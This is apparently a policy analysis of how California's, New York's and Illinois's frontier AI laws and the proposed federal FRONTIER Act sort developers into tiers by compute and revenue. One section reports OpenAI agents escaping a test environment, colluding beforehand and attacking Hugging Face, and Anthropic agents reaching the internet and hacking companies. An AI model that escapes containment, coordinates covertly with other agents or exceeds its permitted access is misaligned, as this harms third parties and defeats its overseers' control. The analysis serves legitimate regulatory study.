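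### Chinese developers

Chinese developers divide in much the same way. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have so much revenue that they could only be in the upper tier or outside both tiers. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are specialist labs with much smaller sales.

Alibaba had revenue of about 996 billion yuan, or $137 billion, in the year to March 2025. Tencent had about 660 billion yuan in 2024, or more than $90 billion. ByteDance reportedly had about $155 billion in 2024. Each would have had to lose over 99% of that revenue to fall below the revenue threshold in 2025 or 2026.

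Their compute, and that of the smaller labs, is easier to estimate than Google's or OpenAI's because Chinese developers often publish their models' parameters and token counts. Applying the rule of thumb to figures the companies have released gives these totals for training before reinforcement learning:

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
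| Tencent Hunyuan-Large (2024) | 52 billion | 7 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3% |
| Alibaba Qwen3-235B (2025) | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 | 5% |
| Moonshot Kimi K2.5 (2026) | 32 billion | 30.5 trillion | 5.9 × 10^24 | 6% |
| Z.ai GLM-5 (2026) | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 | 7% |

The figure for Kimi K2.5 combines the original K2 run with the further training that produced K2.5, as the statutes require. Even GLM-5, the largest in the table, would be a frontier model only if its reinforcement learning took more than 13 times as much compute as its original run.

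The table is biased toward open models, and the biggest companies also have closed ones. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max has more than a trillion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, but Alibaba hasn't said how many of the parameters are active. Its training would have reached 10^26 operations only if the model used about 463 billion parameters per token, nearly half the total. Qwen3-235B uses 9% of its parameters per token, so Qwen3-Max is very probably below the threshold too, though a later and larger model might not be.

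ByteDance is the hardest of the six to judge. It has disclosed less about its main models than the others, and it is the only Chinese company on Epoch AI's list of developers known to have the hardware for very large runs. That list comes from a search for models above 10^25 operations, so being on it isn't evidence that ByteDance has trained a model above 10^26. ByteDance's tier is unknown, but it is more likely to be in the upper tier than Alibaba or Tencent.

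China's total supply of chips is large enough to allow such a run. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that about 10% of the world's AI computing power has gone to China since 2022, against 72% to the United States. Ten percent of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would be about 2 million. A developer with just 1% of China's share would have 20,000, enough to reach the threshold in about 145 days. But every Chinese lab and internet company is competing for those chips, and the smaller labs have strong reasons to keep their runs cheap.

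Z.ai would fall in the lower tier if it did train a frontier model, because its 2024 revenue was about 312 million yuan ($43 million). That revenue would have had to grow more than elevenfold in a year to pass $500 million. Moonshot's tier would be less certain because it is private and hasn't published accounts.

DeepSeek's own revenue is probably small, because it sells access to its models cheaply and gives the models away. But its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also founded and controls High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, and companies under common control are affiliates. Suppose the fund managed $10 billion, charged 1% a year and kept a fifth of its profits. In a year when its investments gained 25%, it would earn $100 million in management fees and $500 million from its share of the profits. If DeepSeek had trained a frontier model, it would then be in the upper tier the following year, even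 with no revenue of its own.

### Whether the laws reach them

A Chinese company above both the compute and revenue thresholds would be covered by each law only if it also fell within that law's reach. New York's law covers frontier models that are developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. The word "operating" could be important for open-weight models. If a bank downloads one and runs it on a server in Manhattan, the model is operating in New York, even if its developer has no customers there and doesn't know the bank is using it.

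SB 53 contains no such clause. Morrison Foerster (2025) addresses its advice to any company that "does business in California and develops foundation models", and most lawyers would probably draw the line there too. Alibaba sells cloud computing in the United States and would have trouble arguing that it does no business in California. A lab that only posts its model's parameters on an American website for anyone to download could make that argument more easily.

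To hear a case against a foreign company, a court in either state generally needs to find that the company deliberately directed some of its business at that state. Selling subscriptions to Californians would help show this in California, but a download by a stranger might not be enough. A state that won could collect a penalty from the company's American bank account, but collecting it in China would be far harder.

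For now, most of this makes no practical difference, because the Chinese models with published compute figures are far below the threshold of 10^26 operations. The compute test also leaves out models that the legislators might have wanted to hear about. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 leads the open-weight models on Epoch AI's index of cyber abilities, where it matches the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, it built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by studying security fixes that hadn't yet reached users. Z.ai may have trained GLM-5.3 with more compute than GLM-5, but it would have needed more than 14 times GLM-5's compute for either law to apply.

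### How many companies are in each tier

Each company stays in the same tier for 2026 and 2027 unless it begins training its first frontier model, because none of the companies known or thought to have passed the compute threshold has annual revenue close to $500 million.

| Company | Evidence of a run above 10^26 | Revenue test | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Accepts the duties; no total published | Far above | Upper tier, confirmed |
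| Anthropic | Accepts the duties; most 2026 models below | Far above | Upper tier, confirmed |
| xAI | Estimates for Grok 3 and Grok 4 | Above | Upper tier, likely |
| Google | Chips and several generations of models | Far above | Upper tier, likely |
| Meta | Chips; largest documented model at half the line | Far above | Upper tier, likely |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia | Unclear | Far above | Unknown: upper tier or not covered |
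| ByteDance | Hardware only | Far above | Unknown: upper tier or not covered |
| Alibaba, Tencent | Documented models far below | Far above | Probably not covered; otherwise upper tier |
| Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab, Reflection AI | Money, but no documented run | Below | Unknown: lower tier or not covered |
| Mistral | Documented model far below | Below for 2025, perhaps above for 2026 | Probably not covered |
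| Cohere | Documented model far below | Below for 2025 | Probably not covered |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot | Documented models far below | Uncertain | Probably not covered |
| Z.ai | Documented model far below | Below for 2025 | Probably not covered |

The upper tier therefore has two confirmed members and three likely ones. Four more companies could plausibly belong, which would bring the total to nine. Alibaba and Tencent would bring it to eleven if their unpublished models turned out to be much larger than their published ones.

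That range fits the forecast in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025), which projected ten notable models above 10^26 operations by 2026. One developer can easily account for two or three of them, so ten models would imply perhaps four to eight companies. The true number of models may be lower, because the projection was made before Anthropic showed how much a developer could do below that threshold.

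The lower tier has no confirmed or likely members. Three labs could be in it, but it is not known whether any of them has begun a single training run large enough to qualify. The tier may be empty, or it may include a lab that is training its first frontier model in private. Such a lab could go unnoticed because it would not have to publish a framework, register in New York or, until it released the model, publish a transparency report.

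## How the thresholds are reviewed, copied and could be overridden

Both states set their thresholds as fixed numbers, which go out of date as training methods improve, computing gets cheaper and inflation erodes the value of $500 million. California has a yearly process for reviewing its figures. Illinois has copied them, and a federal bill introduced in July 2026 would have blocked most of the state duties attached to them.

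### California's yearly review

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether and how to update three definitions. The aim, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, is for "frontier model" to cover foundation models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" to cover companies at that frontier, and "large frontier developer" to cover the well-resourced companies among them.

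None of these aims is stated in operations or dollars, so the department can recommend a different kind of test. For example, it could propose adding research spending to the upper tier's definition. SB 53 puts a lab with $3 billion from investors and no customers in the lower tier, even though the lab is well resourced by any ordinary standard.

In making its recommendations, the department has to consider:

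- similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules;
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies;
- how early a company can tell whether the law covers it, ideally before it trains or deploys a model;
- how simple the test is to apply;
- whether anyone other than the developer can verify the result.

A developer can tell early whether a model will cross the compute threshold, because it plans large training runs in advance, but outsiders have trouble verifying this. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations surprised specialists who had tried to estimate the figures. Requiring developers to publish each model's training compute would help, but that would be a new duty, and the review covers only the definitions. The department could instead recommend a definition that presumes a highly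 capable model is above the threshold unless its developer shows otherwise, though that would make the test less simple.

The same disclosure is a reason to recommend a lower figure, since the definition may no longer reach all the models at the frontier.

According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department will review only public comments received through its online form before 1 June 2026. That deadline fell the month before the Hugging Face incident and six months before Anthropic's disclosure, so the comments could not address either. The department can still consider both, because the statute requires it to assess "recent evidence and developments". But the form told people not to submit confidential information, so developers could not use it to explain unpublished training figures.

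California Agency Reports' *Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, the state's record of reports due under that section, showed no filing in August 2026. The legislature can ignore the first report when it arrives. An ordinary California bill passed in 2027 would take effect on 1 January 2028, though one passed by a two-thirds vote can take effect immediately. The first review is therefore unlikely to move any company between tiers before 2028. In 2025, legislators removed a provision from the bill that would have let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation, which could have been faster.

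The department must align its recommendations with any definition adopted in a federal law or regulation, as far as this is consistent with SB 53's purposes. No such definition exists yet. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* points out that the 10^26 figure matches the one in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act uses a lower figure, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10^25 operations. The department must consider the European figure but doesn't have to follow it.

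### What New York's office can change

New York's office, DIGIT, can write rules under the RAISE Act and recommend changes to it. But its rules have to be consistent with the statute, so they couldn't lower the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations or the revenue threshold from $500 million to $200 million. Changing a threshold requires a bill in both California and New York.

The two states' definitions could therefore stop matching. Suppose California lowers its compute threshold to 10^25 operations for 2028 and New York doesn't. A company with $2 billion in revenue, whose largest model took 5 × 10^25 operations to train, would have to publish a risk framework under California law but would have no obligations under New York's. New Yorkers could read the framework online, but their Attorney General couldn't penalize the company for breaking it, and DIGIT wouldn't receive the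 company's incident reports.

### The Hugging Face incident

*OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had communicated and worked together beforehand. Anthropic agents had also reached the internet from an internal environment and hacked into companies.

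SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the attack, because the attack didn't meet the law's injury condition for loss of control. That condition applies whatever the size of the models involved. The models may also have been below the compute threshold of 10^26 operations, but OpenAI hasn't published their training compute.

The table shows whether, under various changes to SB 53, a frontier developer would have to report a similar escape in which nobody is hurt. It excludes the deception category, which might already cover some escapes.

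| Change to SB 53 | Model above 10^26 | Model between 10^25 and 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| None | No report | No report |
| Lower the compute line to 10^25 | No report | No report |
| Drop the injury condition for loss of control | Report | No report |
| Make both changes | Report | Report |

Lowering the compute threshold would not by itself ensure that legislators hear about escapes like this one. They would first need to change the definition of an incident, which the yearly review doesn't cover.

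### The November recommendations

In September 2026, two years after vetoing tougher legislation, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans for AI (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The Government Operations Agency wrote the resulting report after consulting the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI regulation at Johns Hopkins University. Newsom released it on 18 November. The report is separate from the yearly review by the Department of Technology, which is part of the same agency.

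The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the main proposals:

- The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, and companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.
- Companies would report more kinds of safety incident and prepare verified plans for shutting down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
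- The state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

The list doesn't add a compute or revenue threshold or redefine the tiers. The words "all AI companies" could still change the tiers more than any new threshold would. Read literally, they include a start-up that has trained one small model, which SB 53 doesn't cover. The compute and revenue tests would then determine only which companies have duties beyond the baseline. On a narrower reading, the state would set common standards for the companies that SB 53 already covers. The lower tier would have to meet the same minimum as the upper tier, which currently writes its own commitments.

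The cost of testing will push legislators toward the narrower reading, or toward keeping some size threshold. If independent testing cost $500,000 per model, testing one model would take 0.1% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 10% for a company with $5 million.

Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Newsom asked Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as a floor. His successor, Xavier Becerra, takes office in January and has promised to work with the legislature on Newsom's recommendations. A bill would have to define the terms that the recommendations leave undefined.

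Scott Singer and twelve co-authors wrote *Trust but Verify*, a guide to SB 53, for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute. It came out eight days before the recommendations and puts more weight than they do on gathering evidence. The guide presents SB 53 as a response to the dilemma that rules written too early may lock in bad policy, while waiting leaves the public exposed. But it doesn't treat the current law as sufficient, and concludes that California will need better information about serious incidents and a response to recursive self-improvement.

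If the law's main purpose is to gather evidence, there is a case for covering many companies with light duties. A state learns nothing from companies below the compute threshold, and a half-page transparency report takes them little work. This doesn't justify extending the upper tier's duties to them.

### A compute line of 10^25

Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for laws to cover large developers' models starting at 10^25 operations. Its federal proposal uses either AI revenue or AI research spending to decide which developers are large. The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objects that a 10^25 threshold would eventually cover start-ups.

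The objection is right about the compute line taken alone. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $13.9 million, which many start-ups can already raise. If the price halved every two years, the same run would cost about $1.7 million in six years. What a start-up would then owe depends on how the law combines the lower line with the revenue test. California could lower the line for everybody, or only for companies with revenue above $500 million:

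| Company | Group revenue last year | Current law | 10^25 for everybody | 10^25 only above $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with one model at 3 × 10^25 | $20 million | Not covered | Lower tier | Not covered |
| Start-up with one model at 2 × 10^26 | $20 million | Lower tier | Lower tier | Lower tier |
| Software company with one model at 3 × 10^25 | $2 billion | Not covered | Upper tier | Upper tier |
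| Large lab with one model at 2 × 10^26 and ten at 5 × 10^25 | $4 billion | Upper tier, one model covered | Upper tier, eleven models covered | Upper tier, eleven models covered |

The last column shows why most of Sacks's objection does not hold. A start-up that trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations would have no duties until the year after its revenue passed $500 million, when few people would still consider it a start-up. A small lab controlled by a rich company could have duties sooner, because the parent's revenue counts. Anthropic's proposal goes further and drops the lower tier, so the start-up in the second row would have no duties.

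If the threshold were lowered to 10^25 operations, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth (roughly 5.2 × 10^25) and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 (1.8 × 10^25) would both be frontier models, based on published figures. Placing the two companies in the upper tier would then no longer depend on guesses about unpublished training runs. Alibaba would probably join them if the law applied to it, since its Qwen3-Max would pass 10^25 if it used about 46 billion parameters for each token, less than 5% of its total.

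The two ways of lowering the line would affect Mistral differently. The 3,000 chips that trained Mistral Large 3 would need about 96 days to perform 10^25 operations, so the model could well be above the lower line. If the line applied to all developers, Mistral would be in the lower tier for 2026. If it applied only to developers with revenue above $500 million, Mistral would be outside the law for 2026 and would enter the upper tier for 2027 if it met its revenue forecast.

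Z.ai's GLM-5 would still be below the threshold if only its original run of 6.8 × 10^24 operations counted, but reinforcement learning that used 50% more compute on top of that would put it above.

A threshold of 10^25 operations would also become outdated. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three every year, the rate Vladimir Nesov guessed for 2026, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and 3.7 × 10^24 in three. Lowering the threshold by a factor of ten would therefore offset a little over two years of such progress. California's yearly review could recommend lowering it further, but each change would need a new bill.

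### Illinois

Illinois became the third state with a law of this kind when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in early July 2026. McDermott describes an upper tier with the same two tests as California and New York, a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The act's definition of an affiliate also follows those of the other two states.

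McDermott describes the act as applying to large frontier developers. The act may also have a lower tier that this description omits, since its definition of catastrophic risk refers to "a frontier developer", without the word "large". Summaries of the other two laws often omit their lower tier.

Illinois's main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* contrasts with the California and New York laws. Only developers in the upper tier have to pay for one. Crossing $500 million in revenue therefore costs more in Illinois, and a lab near that threshold has a stronger reason to delay a contract until January to stay below it.

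Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the Illinois act's whistleblower rules and its duty to file a disclosure with the state begin when the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, while its framework and audit requirements begin on 1 January 2028. A lab that first passes $500 million in revenue in 2026 will need a framework in California and New York a year before it needs one in Illinois. By then the Illinois framework should take little extra work, and the main change will be the audit.

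Davis Wright Tremaine believes the three states have in effect created a national standard, because frontier developers will deploy their models in those states and everywhere else. The standard is strongest while the thresholds match, because if one state changes its compute threshold, a company can be a frontier developer in that state alone.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would create federal tiers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the bill. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that it was introduced on 23 July 2026 with four other sponsors.

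The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model much as the states do. The copy on Rep. Lori Trahan's website shows the compute threshold as 10 multiplied by 26, or 260 operations. Her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the intended figure of 10^26.

The bill departs from the state laws above that line, where it has three tiers and measures spending as well as revenue:

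| | California, New York and Illinois | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Compute line | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year | Revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion, both over the preceding 36 months |
| Very large frontier developer | No such tier | Revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion, both over the preceding 36 months |
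| When a company's tier normally changes | 1 January | The first day of any month |
| Who can change the figures | State legislature | Congress, or the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who can only raise them |

Developers in all three federal tiers would publish transparency reports and report incidents. A large developer would also publish a framework, register with the Commerce Department and undergo a yearly audit, which would check only whether it had followed that framework. A very large developer would hire a licensed independent verification organization to assess whether its safeguards were adequate, which is a more demanding check than the audit.

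Four hypothetical labs, each with a model above 10^26 operations, would come out as follows:

| Lab | Revenue | AI development spending over 36 months | Tier in California and New York | Tier under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secretive lab | None | $3 billion | Lower | Lowest |
| Well-funded start-up | $60 million, all last year | $1.5 billion | Lower | Large |
| Rich newcomer | $8 billion a year | $300 million | Upper | Lowest |
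| Established lab | $20 billion a year | $30 billion | Upper | Very large |

The spending test moves the well-funded start-up to a higher tier, and the revenue test hardly delays this, since $50 million over three years averages less than $17 million a year. The secretive lab stays in the bottom tier because a large developer has to meet both tests, so the framework duty would not apply to it under the federal bill, just as it does not under SB 53.

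The monthly calculation also shortens the lag. The invented lab spent $1.3 billion on research and development in 2028, released its model on 1 February 2029 and earned $300 million that year. If its sales came in evenly after the release, it would pass $50 million by the end of March and become a large developer on 1 April 2029. Its framework would be due 90 days later, on 30 June, assuming the bill had been law for at least a year. Under SB 53, the lab wouldn't need one until 1 January 2031.

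The bill defines spending broadly to include AI development, training, security and evaluation, whether or not the system is general-purpose, so a lab couldn't subtract what it spent on AI for warehouse robots. Spending counts when the company pays or incurs it, regardless of how the accounts treat it. A company that bought $1 billion of chips for training would therefore reach the spending threshold that month, instead of over the years in which it wrote them off. Spending on chips that both serve customers and train models would be hard to measure, because only the share attributable to development counts.

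The bill also counts affiliates' revenue and spending, but its definition of an affiliate seems to contain a mistake. The state laws include companies that control each other "directly or indirectly", while the bill includes only control through an intermediary. Read literally, the bill would treat a phone maker as a lab's affiliate if it owned the lab through a holding company, but not if it held the shares itself.

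Developers would have to report a wider range of incidents than under the state laws, including loss of control of a frontier model, even if no one is injured, and theft of its weights. They would have to report an escape like the one in July if the model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations.

The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. At least every two years, the official would have to consider whether to raise the figures for compute, revenue or spending, taking account of better algorithms, better chips and inflation. The bill requires the official to set each threshold so that it covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leaves out the rest. But if models trained with 4 × 10^25 operations turned out to present such a risk, the official would have no power to cover them. This limit protects small companies from a regulator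 who wants wider authority, but better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold as well as to raise it. California's review can recommend raising or lowering its thresholds.

### What preemption would do to the state tiers

Federal law can override, or preempt, state law. A bipartisan draft from Trahan and Obernolte in June 2026 proposed preempting state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The preemption in the July bill had no end date. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, argued that a uniform standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules, although the three state laws then used the same thresholds.

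Section 9 of the July text would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. Trahan's summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law the section targets. California could argue that duties in force since January 2026 aren't "new", and the wording gives that argument some support. But the ban on enforcing state laws would have little effect if it exempted every law already in force.

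If the clause did apply to the existing laws, it would remove most of the duties that the state tiers distribute:

| State provision | Likely effect of the July text |
|---|---|
| Transparency reports, both tiers | Blocked |
| Incident reports, both tiers | Blocked |
| Frameworks and internal-use summaries, upper tier | Blocked |
| Illinois audits, upper tier | Blocked |
| New York registration, upper tier | Uncertain |
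| California whistleblower rules, both tiers | Probably survive |
| General laws on consumer protection and public nuisance | Survive |

It is unclear whether the clause would override New York's registration requirement. The registration form asks about ownership, which isn't one of the three areas, but the clause mentions registration as a condition of developing a model. In California, the main remaining use of the tiers would be to determine which companies must protect whistleblowers and which must also run an anonymous reporting channel. Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on general laws, so the clause shouldn't stop it.

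The clause would protect developers of any AI model, regardless of training compute, while the bill's duties begin at 10^26 operations. California couldn't require a safety report for a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, and federal law wouldn't require one either. The July bill would therefore have replaced the current state threshold and prevented a lower one. It would also have blocked the independent testing that Newsom's November report recommends, though perhaps not the emergency shutdown power, which doesn't fit easily into any of the three areas.

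Section 9 also has no delayed start, but large developers would have had at least a year after enactment to publish a federal framework. During that year, there might have been no law in the country requiring them to publish a framework.

In return, state attorneys general could have opted in to receive reports and help enforce the federal duties. Penalties would have run up to $1 million per violation per day, compared with California's limit of $1 million per violation. In Trahan's summary, the penalty for failing to report isn't limited to large developers, so a small lab that hid an incident might have faced a fine that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act allows.

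After the Hugging Face incident, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the July bill's sponsors, pushed for a committee vote in September and new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). LegiScan's record from September shows no action on the bill after it went to two House committees on the day it was introduced.

Trahan outlined a revised version on 19 November, with the full text to follow. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a federal floor, which leaves states free to require more. A company would then follow whichever rule was stricter. If the revised bill kept July's figures, the well-funded start-up in the earlier table would need a framework under federal law, and the rich newcomer would need one under state law.

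Even a federal law that set only minimum standards could change California's tiers. If Congress defined a large frontier developer, the Department of Technology would have to recommend aligning SB 53 with that definition, as far as SB 53's purposes allowed. Adding the federal spending test would serve those purposes because it identifies well-resourced developers. Replacing the $500 million revenue test with it would be harder to justify because the rich newcomer would drop to the lower tier.

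By 4 December the revised FRONTIER Act had two rivals, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures wouldn't start for 18 months. None of the three would preempt stronger state laws. Obernolte, who co-led the July version of the FRONTIER Act, hasn't formally joined the new one. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
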